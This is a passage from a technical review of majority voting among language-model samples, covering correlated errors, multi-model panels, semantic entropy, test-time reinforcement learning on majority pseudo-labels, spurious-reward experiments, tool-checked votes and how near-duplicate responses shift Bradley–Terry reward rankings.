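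*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that errors that varied from sample to sample became much rarer in larger models, while errors that a model repeated in every sample stayed as common or became more common. If this pattern continues as models improve, a larger share of their errors would be ones on which all the samples agree.

Weighting votes by the model's own confidence might help when samples disagree. In the audio study, it raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.4 percentage points at medium agreement and by 2.1 to 2.8 points at low agreement. Bahuguna's results are less encouraging. When Qwen gave an answer that differed from its own majority, it typically assigned its chosen letter odds of at least 780 million to one over the next best. Across the whole test, confidence was slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones. But voting compares answers to the same question, and among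 those, confidence did not detectably differ between right and wrong answers.

### Polling five models

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) report the broadest negative result in *Consensus is Not Verification*. They drew 25 samples per question from each of five open models, which had between 4 billion and 235 billion parameters, and pooled them into 125 votes per question. All the questions had two possible answers. One hundred tested reading and factual knowledge, 100 tested common sense, 100 asked about events after the models' training data ended, and 35 came from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult expert test. The ICML conference lists a 2026 paper, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, which is probably the published version, since its summary describes the same argument and kinds of test.

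The researchers compared five ways to choose an answer:

- take the majority answer
- take the answer that came with the highest stated confidence
- weight each vote by its stated confidence
- weight each vote by how popular the model expected the answer to be
- apply the "surprisingly popular" rule

None of these consistently beat a single sample, and some helped on one set of questions but hurt on another. A vote among samples from gpt-oss-20b alone scored 79.9% on the factual questions, compared with 74.0% for its average sample. On the common-sense questions, the vote scored only 38.9%, compared with 62.5% for the average sample. A drop this large is possible if the right answer narrowly loses to a wrong one on many questions, because the vote then scores zero on those questions even though some of the samples were right.

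The tests were too small to rule out modest benefits. With 100 questions, the margin of error on a vote's accuracy was about 9 percentage points either way, which is larger than most of the gains Oh and Lee measured. The forecasting questions are also a weaker test than they appear, because single answers from every model were right between 49% and 53% of the time. If no model has useful information about an event, a vote has nothing to combine.

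### The surprisingly popular rule

Prelec, Seung and McCoy devised the "surprisingly popular" rule in 2017 for cases where most people are wrong but a minority know the truth. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give it. The rule picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues illustrate it with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 80% of people vote yes and expect 95% of others to agree. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but also know that most people will get it wrong, so they predict that 80% will vote yes. The average prediction is

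0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%

Only 80% voted yes, so "no" is more popular than expected and the rule correctly chooses it. The 20% have to know both the answer and the common mistake. If they misjudged the crowd as badly as everyone else, the rule could fail.

The rule was usually wrong on the 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where choosing the opposite of its answer would have been right 80% of the time. An appendix to the paper describes large gains from the rule on these questions, but individual models' accuracy figures, between 8% and 29%, support the main text.

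The result probably has more to do with the questions than with the rule. The exam's creators rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer, so a yes-or-no question was more likely to get in if models tended to answer it wrongly. Majority votes by the five individual models were right on only 9% to 29% of these questions, so reversing them would have been right on 71% to 91%. Selecting questions this way can therefore reverse the results of almost any rule based on the models' votes. On the other tests, the reversed rule did about as well as chance, so a developer could not know in advance whether to follow the rule or its opposite.

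### Agreement about random strings

Models might agree because they have learned the same facts or the same misconceptions. To remove both influences, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D, none of which was right.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two models agree only as often as their general preferences for each letter would predict, and 1 when they always agree. Some pairs reached 0.35. If two models would agree 25% of the time by chance, that kappa means they agreed about 51% of the time.

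A shared preference for one letter cannot explain this agreement, because kappa corrects for it. The two models must have reacted to individual strings in similar ways. The researchers attribute this to shared inductive biases, meaning tendencies that come from how the models are built and trained. A simpler possibility is that models tend to choose a letter they have just read, since many of the strings would contain one of the four. Repeating the test with strings that contain none of those letters would help separate the explanations. Either way, the experiment shows that two models can agree well above chance when neither has any evidence for its answer.

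### Does voting in mathematics depend on a checker?

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that voting works in mathematics because verifiers, such as proof checkers, can filter out wrong answers. But self-consistency doesn't use a verifier. In Oh and Lee's experiments, the program only counted matching answers, and accuracy still rose on both mathematics tests for all three models. It also rose on factual questions.

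In a different method, the software generates many solutions and keeps any that pass a verifier's check. This method can find a right answer that a vote would discard because it appears only once in 100 samples.

The number of possible answers better explains much of the difference. The right answer to a mathematics problem can win with less than half the votes because the wrong votes can be split among several answers, whereas the right answer to a yes-or-no question needs more than half. In this respect, two-option questions are the least favourable case for voting, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues chose them as the most favourable.

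In their own mathematics results, the amount of scattering varied by test and model. They took 128 problems from each of two tests, drew 200 samples per problem and looked at the problems where the majority answer was wrong. The most common wrong answer accounted for 65% to 87% of the wrong samples on MATH, depending on the model, and 20% to 63% on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). These percentages cover only problems with a wrong majority answer, where mistakes are bound to be more concentrated than on other problems.

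The number of possible answers can't fully explain the gains, because Oh and Lee also found gains on multiple-choice tests. The models must also favour the right answer on enough questions, and they do so much more often on some tests than on others.

### Panels of different models

How much a panel of different models helps depends on how often its members make the same mistake.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 304 four-option legal questions. On average, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. This figure would be too high if it included questions that only one model missed, because a single wrong answer would count as full agreement. Even so, it suggests that certain wrong options attracted many models.

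A majority vote among all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best. But voting would have helped someone who had to pick a model at random, because the vote beat 11 of the 15 models and the average model was right on only 74.6% of the questions.

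At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The researchers take this as evidence of collective knowledge, but it is not, because 15 models guessing independently among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

Ding also found that models from different companies share errors. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed 14 of the 46 GPQA questions that both models answered, and they gave the same wrong answer to 10 of them. Their preferences for certain answer letters would have produced about five matches (38%). The numbers are small, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance.

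Giving every model the same evidence can strengthen both right and wrong majorities. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) asked 34 models 169 radiology questions, first without help and then with a report of relevant medical information that was the same for every model. The average share of models that answered correctly rose from 74% to 81%. The majority grew for a right answer on 95 questions and for a wrong answer on 11.

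In both conditions, the size of the majority correlated at almost 0.9 with the share of models that were right. Much of this correlation is automatic, because when the majority answer is right, the share of models in the majority is also the share that are right. The correlation is therefore weaker support for trusting agreement than it appears.

Majority votes among models can be very accurate on clearly defined tasks. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz, 2026) compared the majority labels of 11 models with human labels on tasks that involved sorting texts into fixed categories. On encyclopedia summaries with 14 categories, such as company, artist and building, the vote scored 0.987 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Votes often matched or beat the best individual models. They were less reliable at judging why one scientific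 paper cited another, a task whose categories are harder to tell apart.

### When to override the vote

If a majority answer is wrong, the right answer may still be among the other samples. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured how often this happens with three open reasoning models and 150 problems from recent mathematics competitions. A vote among 16 samples was right in 78.4% of cases, and the right answer appeared among the 16 in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the samples 43% of the time. In the other 57% of wrong votes, choosing a different answer from the same samples could not have helped.

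Ma and Zhang then tried to correct the votes by having the models write Python programs that computed the answers, for example by searching through every possibility. They ran eight programs per problem and replaced the majority answer only if enough programs agreed on a different answer.

| Programs that had to agree | Wrong votes corrected, per 100 cases | Right votes broken, per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
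| 5 of 8 | 2.81 | 0.67 |
| 6 of 8 | 2.59 | 0 |
| 7 of 8 | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 of 8 | 1.70 | 0 |

Requiring six programs to agree gave the largest net gain, correcting about one wrong vote in eight without turning any right votes wrong. The lack of such errors doesn't prove that stricter rules are safe, because few votes changed. Requiring all eight programs to agree changed the answers to only eight different problems.

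The programs were often unusable because they crashed, ran out of time or merely printed an answer. For 40% of the wrong votes, fewer than six programs gave a usable result. A program can also run without errors but solve the wrong problem, so the programs are not equivalent to an answer key.

Running the programs does seem to have contributed something that the model could not supply on its own. In an earlier comparison with gpt-oss-20b, running them changed 15 votes and raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. When the model had to predict what the same programs would print, its predictions changed no votes. But the 15 changes involved only five problems.

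Eight additional ordinary solutions from the same model helped much less. They raised accuracy by 0.7 points when five had to agree, by 0.1 points when six had to, and not at all under stricter rules. These samples came from the same distribution as the first 16, so they usually supported the same answer or failed to agree on another.

Solutions from a stronger model could correct far more mistakes, but they made the weaker model's vote unnecessary. The weakest of the three models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, scored 69.6% on its own. Letting Qwen3-30B override it when five of Qwen3-30B's eight solutions agreed raised the score to 83.6%. A simple vote among those eight solutions alone scored 84.0%.

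### Grouping answers by meaning

Votes are easy to count when the answer is a number or a letter. In longer answers, the same claim can appear in many different wordings. Suppose a model explains ten times why leaves turn yellow in autumn:

| Answer | Samples |
|---|---|
| "Cold weather kills the leaves" | 4 |
| "Their chlorophyll breaks down" | 3 |
| "The chlorophyll in them decomposes" | 2 |
| "Chlorophyll in the leaves degrades" | 1 |

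A program that counts identical sentences would choose the explanation about cold weather, which has four votes. But the other three sentences all give the explanation about chlorophyll, so that explanation has six votes in total and should win.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, groups answers in this way to measure how much a model's claims vary. As Jerge and Evans describe it, the method compares answers by entailment, meaning that one statement has to be true if the other is. It works in four steps:

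1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Use a language model to judge, for each pair, whether the first answer entails the second and the second entails the first.
3. Put answers that entail each other into the same group.
4. Calculate the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread.

If p₁, p₂ and so on are the groups' shares of the answers, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

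For the four wordings in the example, with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.28 using natural logarithms. Grouping them by meaning gives shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and the entropy falls to 0.67. If every answer had the same meaning, the grouped entropy would be zero. A high grouped entropy means that the model's answers conflict in meaning, not just wording.

Entailment has to hold in both directions because a detailed answer can entail a vague one without meaning the same thing. "Chlorophyll breaks down and reveals yellow pigments" entails "chlorophyll breaks down", but the second answer doesn't entail the first. Under a strict rule, these answers go into different groups, even though someone who only wanted to know about chlorophyll would count them together. The counts therefore depend on how much detail matters for the question.

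Some later methods use degrees of similarity in place of separate groups. Oh and Lee append six specially trained tokens to each answer and use the model's internal response to them as a summary of its meaning. They then score how similar each answer is to the rest:

wᵢ = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ exp(Sᵢⱼ / 0.5)

Here N is the number of answers, Sᵢⱼ is the similarity between answers i and j, and the sum runs over every answer except i. The exponential gives close matches much more weight than distant ones. The software returns the answer with the highest score, which is usually in the largest group.

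An older method, universal self-consistency, puts all the answers into one prompt and asks the model to choose the most consistent. Oh and Lee compared it with their own method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, using the smaller Llama model and requiring written answers. Their method chose an answer from the largest group more often (93% of the time, compared with 81%), but its chosen answers were truthful slightly less often (43.5%, compared with 44.2%).

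Grouping answers by meaning stops paraphrases from splitting the vote, but it can't detect a false claim that the model repeats every time. If all ten answers wrongly gave the cold weather as the cause, each in different words, they would form one group with an entropy of zero, just as ten correct explanations would. *Too Consistent to Detect* tested four types of error detection on these repeated mistakes, and all four performed poorly. Adding evidence from a second model's internal state improved detection considerably, because different models often repeat different errors. This evidence should help less with errors that both models share.

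## Reinforcement learning experiments: training on the majority answer

Taking a majority vote among a model's sampled answers requires extra computation for every question. Researchers have therefore tried training the model to give the majority answer directly, by rewarding it when its answer matches its own most common one. The reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so training reinforces the majority answer even when it is wrong.

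### Test-time reinforcement learning

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced the best-known version. They call it test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the questions of the test itself, without seeing the answers. Each round has five steps:

1. The model writes 64 solutions to a question.
2. A program extracts the final answers and finds the most common one. This becomes the pseudo-label, an answer treated as correct during training although no one has checked it.
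3. A solution earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't. To save computation, only 32 of the 64 solutions go into training.
4. An update makes the rewarded solutions more probable and the others less probable.
5. The updated model answers the question again, and a new vote replaces the old pseudo-label.

The table shows accuracy in percent before and after training. The first three tests are competition mathematics, and GPQA is the graduate-level science test.

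| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

Other teams have obtained similar gains. In *TTVS*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the method on several more models, and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters improved from 40.8% to 51.0% on MATH-500.

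On AMC, a model with 1.5 billion parameters finished training with accuracy more than 20 points above that of its original majority vote among 16 samples. This could not have happened if training had only taught the model to repeat its original majority answers. Zuo and colleagues explain that the votes improve as the model does. An update on one question also changes the model's answers to others, so a majority answer that was wrong at the start can be right later.

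Some of the improvement may have come from more responses finishing within the length limit. On the easiest MATH-500 questions, the same small model's average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so many of the original ones may have been cut off before reaching an answer. The method also helped less on harder questions, with gains of 45.4 points at the easiest of five levels and 16.8 at the hardest.

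### Wrong labels and right rewards

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, only 37% of its pseudo-labels were correct, but 92% of its rewards were. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit".

Suppose the right answer to a question is 7, and ten samples give 3 three times, 7 once and six other wrong answers once each. The pseudo-label is the most common answer, 3, which is wrong, but the six other wrong answers still get a reward of 0, as they would with an answer key, so six of the ten rewards are right. The more a model's wrong answers differ from one another, the more often they get the correct reward despite a wrong pseudo-label. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the model's answers.

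The 92% makes the training signal look better than it is. Zuo and colleagues mainly used GRPO, a training algorithm that compares each reward with the others for the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The update makes solutions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. In the example, each solution that reached 3 has an advantage of about +1.53, and each of the other seven, including the right one, about −0.65. The update therefore favours a wrong answer over the right one, even though most of the rewards are correct. Lucky hits can explain why a model stops giving scattered wrong answers, but when the pseudo-label is false, every positive reward goes to a wrong answer.

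### How a small lead grows

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what repeated updates do to a single question. Let p be the probability of the majority answer, and let β be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. If training continued with the same pseudo-label until nothing more could be gained, the new probability would be

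p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p / (1 − p), by e^(1/β), and the probabilities of all other answers shrink by the same factor. A real update produces only part of this change, so the table below assumes that each update multiplies the odds by 1.5.

On the first question, the right answer starts at 40%, one wrong answer at 45%, and other answers at a combined 15%. On the second, the right answer starts at 45% and the main wrong answer at 40%. The vote is assumed to pick the most probable answer each time.

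| Updates | Right answer, starting behind | Its main rival | Right answer, starting ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 1 | 32.7% | 55.1% | 55.1% |
| 2 | 25.6% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| 3 | 19.3% | 73.4% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 14.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| 5 | 10.1% | 86.1% | 86.1% |

A five-point difference in the right answer's starting probability has grown to 76 points. He et al. prove that if the majority answer never changes and every update raises its probability, that probability approaches 100%, whether or not the answer is right.

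Chance can change the outcome early on. With 64 samples, the right answer to the first question would win the opening vote outright about 31% of the time. One update would then raise its probability to 50% and lower its rival's to 37.5%, making it the favourite in the next vote. After five updates in the wrong direction, the right answer would have almost no chance of winning.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

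The table treats each question separately, but a developer trains one model on many questions. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on a large set of mathematics problems, using majority answers in one run and correct answers in another. At first, the majority answers worked as well as the correct ones or better. Later, the model gave the same answer to a question more and more often, while its accuracy on three other tests fell. The team tried many settings, but even the most stable ones only delayed the decline to about 1,000 updates.

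One experiment trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time. The reward was the model's confidence in its own solution rather than a majority vote, but the paper's theory predicts a similar effect from both. Training changed whether the model's most probable answer was right for only three problems. For the other 22, it made the model more certain of the answer it already preferred.

But a false pseudo-label can reinforce an error on one problem and also reinforce habits that help the model solve others. He and colleagues chose six problems on which the highest-rewarded solution was mostly wrong, and trained the model on each separately. Each time, the model learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong.

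### How often the majority is false

In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) found that the share of questions on which the majority answer disagreed with the answer key rose sharply with difficulty across MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024. The 37% label accuracy that Zuo and colleagues found means that 63% of the AIME pseudo-labels were false at the start.

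In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) trained three models on four mathematics tests and selected the problems that each model got worse at or never learned to solve. They then measured how often the correct answer to these problems won the majority vote at each stage of training. With Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, it won nearly 58% of the early votes and almost none in the final third of training.

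Lin and colleagues also tracked the flip rate, the share of recent updates at which a problem's majority answer changed. The correct answer appeared in 41.1% of this model's samples while the flip rate was high, and in 3.3% after the flip rate had collapsed. They call the early period the extinction window, because correct answers are still common enough to win the majority vote, and afterwards they rarely recover.

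The damage was worst where a model had initially answered correctly at least some of the time. The table shows the share of problems on which accuracy fell substantially and the share that stayed unsolved throughout training.

| Model and test | Accuracy fell | Unsolved throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 60.2% | 36.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AMC | 15.6% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AIME 2024 | 6.6% | 76.7% |
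| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 15.8% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AMC | 2.4% | 47.0% |

The first row is hard to reconcile with the other results. The problems with the largest declines made up 53.8% of the test, and the model's accuracy on them fell by 63 points on average. Given how the paper defines the other groups, overall accuracy could have been at most about 32% after training, but Lin and colleagues report that it rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The two figures may come from different points in training.

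The headline comparison also uses uneven criteria. Across models and tests, 21.6% of problems "degraded" and only 0.7% were "learned". A problem counts as degraded if its accuracy starts at 50% or more and falls by over 20 points, but as learned only if its accuracy starts below 15% and reaches at least 50%. A problem that improves from 20% to 90% is classed as "marginal stable". The finding that correct answers disappear is well supported, but the ratio of about 31 to 1 overstates how much more often training does harm than good.

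### Random rewards

Researchers can test how much of the improvement comes from the votes being right by training the same model with rewards that carry no information about correctness. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Spurious Rewards* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
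| The majority answer | 27.1 points |
| A majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 points |
| Nothing in particular (a random half of responses) | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 points |

For the third row, the researchers kept only training questions whose majority answer was wrong and rewarded the model for giving that answer. The model still improved almost as much as it did when rewarded for correct answers. For this model, a large gain is therefore very weak evidence that the pseudo-labels were accurate. Rewarding the majority answer beat random rewards by only 5.7 points.

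The effect depends heavily on the model. Shao and colleagues tested ten models with at most 8 billion parameters each. Random rewards helped both Qwen2.5-Math models, though the smaller one improved more slowly. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly under every reward except the random one. The two OLMo 2 models and four Llama 3 models nearly always gained little or got worse when the reward was random or wrong.

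Test-time reinforcement learning also often failed on the models outside the Qwen family. Bai, Liao and their colleagues improved Llama models with it, so it can work outside that family, but perhaps only with suitable settings.

Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code in 65.0% of its solutions before training, although it had no way to run the code. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% of the time when it didn't. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

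Random rewards should push a habit up as often as down. Shao and colleagues argue that GRPO's clipping rule upsets this balance. The rule limits how much credit training gives for changing a token's probability in one round. With a typical limit of 20%, training gives credit for raising a token's probability from 1% only up to 1.2%, while a token at 90% would reach 100% before the limit applied. The rule therefore holds back rare tokens more than common ones. When the researchers removed it, the steady increase in code use and accuracy disappeared, although individual runs varied widely.

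On this account, training makes a habit more common merely because it was already common. This helped Qwen2.5-Math because its solutions with code were usually better than those without. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98.0% of its solutions, but those solutions were correct less often than the ones without code.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, treats the cause of these gains as unsettled. One rival explanation is that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that on newly created problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. It also notes that the starting accuracy of Qwen's base models depends heavily on prompt format and probably understates their ability.

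Neither code nor memorised test questions can easily explain every case. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the clipping bias is too small to teach a model anything by itself and mainly makes its outputs less varied. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards also helped a Llama model on two kinds of reasoning task, even though the model almost never wrote code. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave an OLMo 2 model random rewards for responding to meaningless strings of tokens. The results depended strongly on whether the prompt also contained instructions for solving a mathematics problem, which suggests that random rewards can strengthen a skill that the prompt brings out.

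A study of majority-answer training therefore needs a random-reward run on the same model, and preferably a test written after that model's training data cutoff. On AIME 2025, which was written after the cutoff for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards clearly outperformed the other rewards, which changed the model's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

### Common and rare solutions under correct rewards

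Frequency matters even when an answer key or a reliable checker provides every reward, because the model can earn a reward only for a solution it produces. If a solution has probability q, the chance that it appears at least once among N samples is

1 − (1 − q)^N

With 32 samples per round, a solution with a probability of 10% appears at least once in 97% of rounds, one with a probability of 1% in 27%, and one with a probability of 0.1% in 3%.

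Common solutions also gain more on average than rare ones when both appear. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, a standard one with a probability of 20% and an unusual one with a probability of 1%, and the other 79% of samples are wrong. The formula from He and colleagues applies to correct rewards too, if p now stands for the total probability of all rewarded solutions. It multiplies both correct solutions by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 20 to 1. Once the wrong solutions have disappeared, the standard solution has risen to 95.2%, a gain of about 75 percentage points, and the unusual one to 4.8%, a gain of less than 4, although both received the same reward.

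Ordinary updates can widen the ratio. Imagine a model that stores a separate score for each solution and turns the scores into probabilities. If J is the total probability of correct solutions, the average update raises the score of a correct solution with probability q in proportion to

q(1 − J)

The standard solution's score then rises 20 times as fast as the unusual one's. A real network doesn't store separate scores, and learning one solution may help with another, so this example shows a tendency but not the size of the effect. After such training, a solution's frequency depends partly on whether it passed the check and partly on how often the model produced it before.

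A developer could counter this by giving extra reward to correct solutions that few other samples share, but this requires a checker to identify which solutions are correct. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that using the majority answer as the label discards anything the minority answers might contribute, including correct answers. But without a checker, rewarding minority answers would also reward wrong ones.

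Lin and colleagues tried such a reward. An answer that lost the vote could still earn a small reward if it had at least a quarter of the votes and the problem's flip rate was high. This raised Llama-3.2-3B's average accuracy on the four tests from 24.1% to 27.6%. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-7B, giving the minority reward too much weight lowered accuracy, which the team attributes to the reward reinforcing wrong answers.

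### Checking votes with tools

The most direct remedy is to change how votes are counted. Liao and colleagues had a second language model write a short Python program to check each solution. If the program's result matched the solution's answer, that solution counted as several votes, typically five.

Suppose 100 samples of the earlier question include 40 right answers and 45 copies of the main wrong one, and the programs confirm half of the right solutions and a fifth of the wrong ones. If each confirmed solution counts as five votes and each unconfirmed one as a single vote, the right answer wins by 120 votes (20 × 5 + 20) to 81 (9 × 5 + 36). If the programs confirmed both answers at the same rate, the wrong answer would still win.

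Tool-checked votes produced higher scores than ordinary votes in all 15 combinations of five models and three mathematics tests. The largest relative improvement was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8% with checking and 15.8% without it. Most of the other gains were between one and four points. Checking helped even when no stronger model did it. On AIME 2024, three models that wrote their own checking programs scored 16.7% rather than 15.8%, 16.9% rather than 13.3%, and 39.8% rather than 36.4%.

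The checks changed the majority answer in only 5.4% of AIME cases, compared with 12.9% on MATH-500. Wrong majority answers are much more common on AIME, so the method probably left most of them uncorrected. The verifiers were right only about 73% to 75% of the time. Counting only the confirmed solutions was less reliable than giving them extra votes. A very weak verifier with half a billion parameters gave worse results than ordinary voting because it often copied the proposed answer into its program or wrote code that didn't run.

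Verification helped much more when the tool was more reliable. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, the verifier translated each solution into a form that a logic solver could check. Training with this verifier raised accuracy from 52.1% to 78.5%, while training on ordinary majority answers lowered it to 48.6%.

### Updating more cautiously

Other methods keep the majority answer but limit what the model learns from it. Wang and colleagues, who separated consistent bias from chance variation in votes, designed one for questions with weak agreement. They pair solutions that match the majority answer with solutions that don't, and train the model to prefer the matching ones. When the vote is close, they give more weight to pairs in which the model already prefers the matching solution, which makes the update more conservative. The method equalled or beat the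 best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of tests and models.

This protects against a majority that another set of samples might reverse, but not against a wrong answer that the model gives nearly every time. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) describes a related method that assigns positive labels only when agreement passes a strict threshold and uses negative labels to rule out some answers. A wrong answer with a strong majority could still pass that threshold.

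Bai and colleagues have the model rephrase a question only when between 12.5% and 87.5% of the original samples agree, then pool the votes across versions. This raised Qwen3-4B's score on MATH-500 to 90.3%, compared with 85.0% for the original method. Pooling could remove an error caused by a particular wording, but if a misconception affects every version, the wrong answer would still get the most votes.

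Early stopping is simple, and in He and colleagues' runs it would have kept the initial gains and avoided the later decline. But it is difficult to know when to stop, because the model's agreement with itself kept rising as its accuracy fell. A developer would need some questions with known answers to detect the decline. He and colleagues also found that training on small sets of questions avoided the general collapse.

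Lin and colleagues apply a similar idea to individual problems. Their full method combines the minority reward with smaller rewards while votes are unstable, and it often skips updates on problems where one answer has become dominant after competing with others. With Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, the method reduced the share of problems with falling accuracy from 60.2% to 28.0%. Average accuracy over the four tests was 29.2%, compared with 24.1% for the original method.

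| Remedy | Result | Can it correct a false majority? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-checked votes (Liao and colleagues) | Better in 15 of 15 comparisons | Yes, if the tool confirms right answers more often than wrong ones |
| Caution when agreement is weak (Wang and colleagues) | Equal or better in 24 of 30 settings | No, but it reduces the effect of unstable votes |
| Pooling votes across rephrasings (Bai and colleagues) | 90.3% against 85.0% for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500 | Only if the error depends on the wording |
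| Flip-rate method (Lin and colleagues) | Declines on 28.0% of problems, down from 60.2% | Not directly, but it can keep a correct minority answer available |
| Early stopping (He and colleagues' curves) | Would keep the gains made before accuracy falls | No |

The results come from different models and baselines, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Only the tool checks add new evidence about which answer is right. Even without tool checks, a wrong answer may lose its majority when training on other questions improves the model, as must have happened in some of Zuo and colleagues' runs.

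## Analyses of preference data: how near-duplicates change the learned reward

Comparisons by human raters add new judgements about quality, which repeated samples from a model do not. But a reward model's score for a response also depends on which other responses the raters saw. Adding near-duplicates of one response can therefore change which response scores highest, even if no rater changes their mind.

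### Fitting a reward to comparisons

In the Bradley–Terry model described earlier, a rater prefers response x to response y with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)), where r is the reward and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). Training looks for the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable. If p(x, y) is the share of raters who prefer x to y, and raters compare every pair equally often, this means minimising

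L(r) = −Σ p(x, y) log σ(r(x) − r(y))

where the sum runs over all pairs in both orders. Developers often add a small penalty on large rewards so that a solution always exists.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that these rewards rank responses by their average win rate, which is the share of comparisons a response wins, averaged over its rivals. To see why, leave out the penalty and set the derivative of L with respect to r(x) to zero:

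Σ p(x, y) = Σ σ(r(x) − r(y))

Both sums run over the rivals y. The left side is the number of wins x actually has, and the right side is the number the fitted rewards predict. The fit has to match each response's total wins, but not the result of each pairing. A response with a higher reward has a higher predicted win rate against every rival, so its actual total must be higher too.

Voting theorists call this ranking the Borda count. In an election, each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score, so it holds only approximately for real reward models.

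### How a near-copy changes the winner

Suppose a user asks how to take up running, and the data contains a brief answer, a clear guide and a rambling guide. Seventy percent of raters want something short and rank the brief answer first, the clear guide second and the rambling guide last. The other 30% want detail and rank the clear guide first, the rambling guide second and the brief answer last.

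Someone then adds a copy of the rambling guide with a few words changed. Raters split evenly between the two versions and treat them alike in every other comparison.

| Response | Average win rate before | Average win rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | (70 + 70) / 2 = 70% | (70 + 70 + 70) / 3 = 70% |
| Clear guide | (30 + 100) / 2 = 65% | (30 + 100 + 100) / 3 = 77% |
| Rambling guide | (30 + 0) / 2 = 15% | (30 + 0 + 50) / 3 = 27% |
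| Near-copy of the rambling guide | – | 27% |

The clear guide now has the highest win rate, although 70% of raters still prefer the brief answer to everything else. Every rater prefers the clear guide to the rambling one, so each added copy of the rambling guide creates more comparisons that the clear guide always wins, while the brief answer wins only 70% of its comparisons with those copies.

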